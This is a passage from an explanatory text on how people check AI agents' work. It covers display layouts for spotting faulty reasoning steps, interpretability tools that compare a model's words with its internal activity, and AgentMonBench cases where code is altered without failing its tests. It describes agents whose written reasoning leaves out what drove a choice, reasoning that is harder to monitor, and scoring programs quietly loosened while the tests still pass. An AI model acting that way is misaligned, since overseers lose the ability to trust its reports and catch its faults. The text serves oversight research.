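The layout of the steps may matter even when their content stays the same. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 125 university students. Each student judged ten step-by-step solutions to school maths problems and named the faulty step in any solution they thought was wrong. The researchers had chosen the faults, such as a wrong calculation or a missing step, in advance.

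One group read plain text. The other three had interactive displays that showed the problem and a summary of its main numbers on one side and the solution on the other. Each quantity had the same colour on both sides.

| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty steps found | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
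| Lines resembling computer code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph of linked quantities | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

The results in the first column are less impressive than they look, because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who marked every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group's average. Each student also saw only one correct solution, so the study provides very little evidence about false alarms, which matter a lot when most of an agent's work is sound.

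Finding the faulty step is better evidence, because a student can't do it just by being suspicious. All three interactive displays did significantly better than plain text on this measure. However, Zhou and colleagues report the same overall test statistic for correct judgements, faulty steps and time, so at least two of the three are probably copying errors. Their separate comparisons found no significant differences in time.

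The experiment doesn't show which feature helped. The summary may have mattered more than the interactive controls, because it let students compare a number in the solution with the same number in the problem at a glance. One problem is to find the area in square feet of a floor 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. If a step gives the room's width as 10 feet, a student who can see "6-inch tiles" beside it can find the mistake. A display for a software agent could similarly put the user's request beside the value the agent entered. But the students could recognise a wrong step because they knew enough maths, and an overseer won't always know enough to recognise a wrong command.

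### Internal activity as a check on words

Links and layouts are less useful when a model's written steps leave out what influenced it. The supplier agent's steps could all be true and clearly laid out, yet omit that the manager's preference decided the choice. Tools that read a model's internal activity, the numbers inside the network, offer another source of evidence because they don't depend on the model's written account.

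Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe one such tool, a "lens" that lists the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Their improved version more reliably shows the intermediate facts a model uses in its reasoning, though they present the work as preliminary. If such a lens showed "manager" while the supplier agent was writing about delivery times, an overseer would have a reason to investigate. That wouldn't prove the remark determined the choice, but the overseer could test this by deleting the remark and running the agent again.

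Developers increasingly need this kind of evidence. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team is concerned that outputs and written reasoning will reveal fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

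According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A translation can be plausible but wrong, like any other explanation, and most overseers can't check it themselves. For now, translations are mainly useful for showing where a model's words and its internal activity seem to disagree, so that somebody can test the difference.

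### When every part passes

Dividing a run into parts makes each check easier, but it can also draw attention away from the whole. The second set in AgentMonBench contains 500 examples of how this can happen. In each one, the researchers changed what a piece of software does without making any of its existing tests fail. One kind of change alters a scoring program that gave credit only for exact matches so that it also accepts answers with a similar meaning. The program runs, the tests pass and the scores look normal, but the scores no longer measure what the instructions specify.

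More subtask checks of the same kind wouldn't reveal such a change. Sun and colleagues wrote a separate test for each change, using an input for which the original and altered versions behave differently. For the scoring program, that input could be an answer with the right meaning but the wrong words. Whoever writes such a test has to know which behaviour matters, and they have to learn that from the instructions or the user, not from the agent's list of completed steps.

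In the invented run of 60 actions, the overseer could add two checks to the six inspections. The first takes one minute and compares everything the agent changed or sent with what the task required. The second takes two minutes and tests the finished result as a whole. Suppose that half of the 30% of faults that don't show in the end states are side effects, and the other half are faults in how the parts combine. If the first check catches two-thirds of the side effects and the second catches two-thirds of the other half, the overseer would find 83% of all faults in six minutes, compared with 63% in three minutes from the inspections alone.
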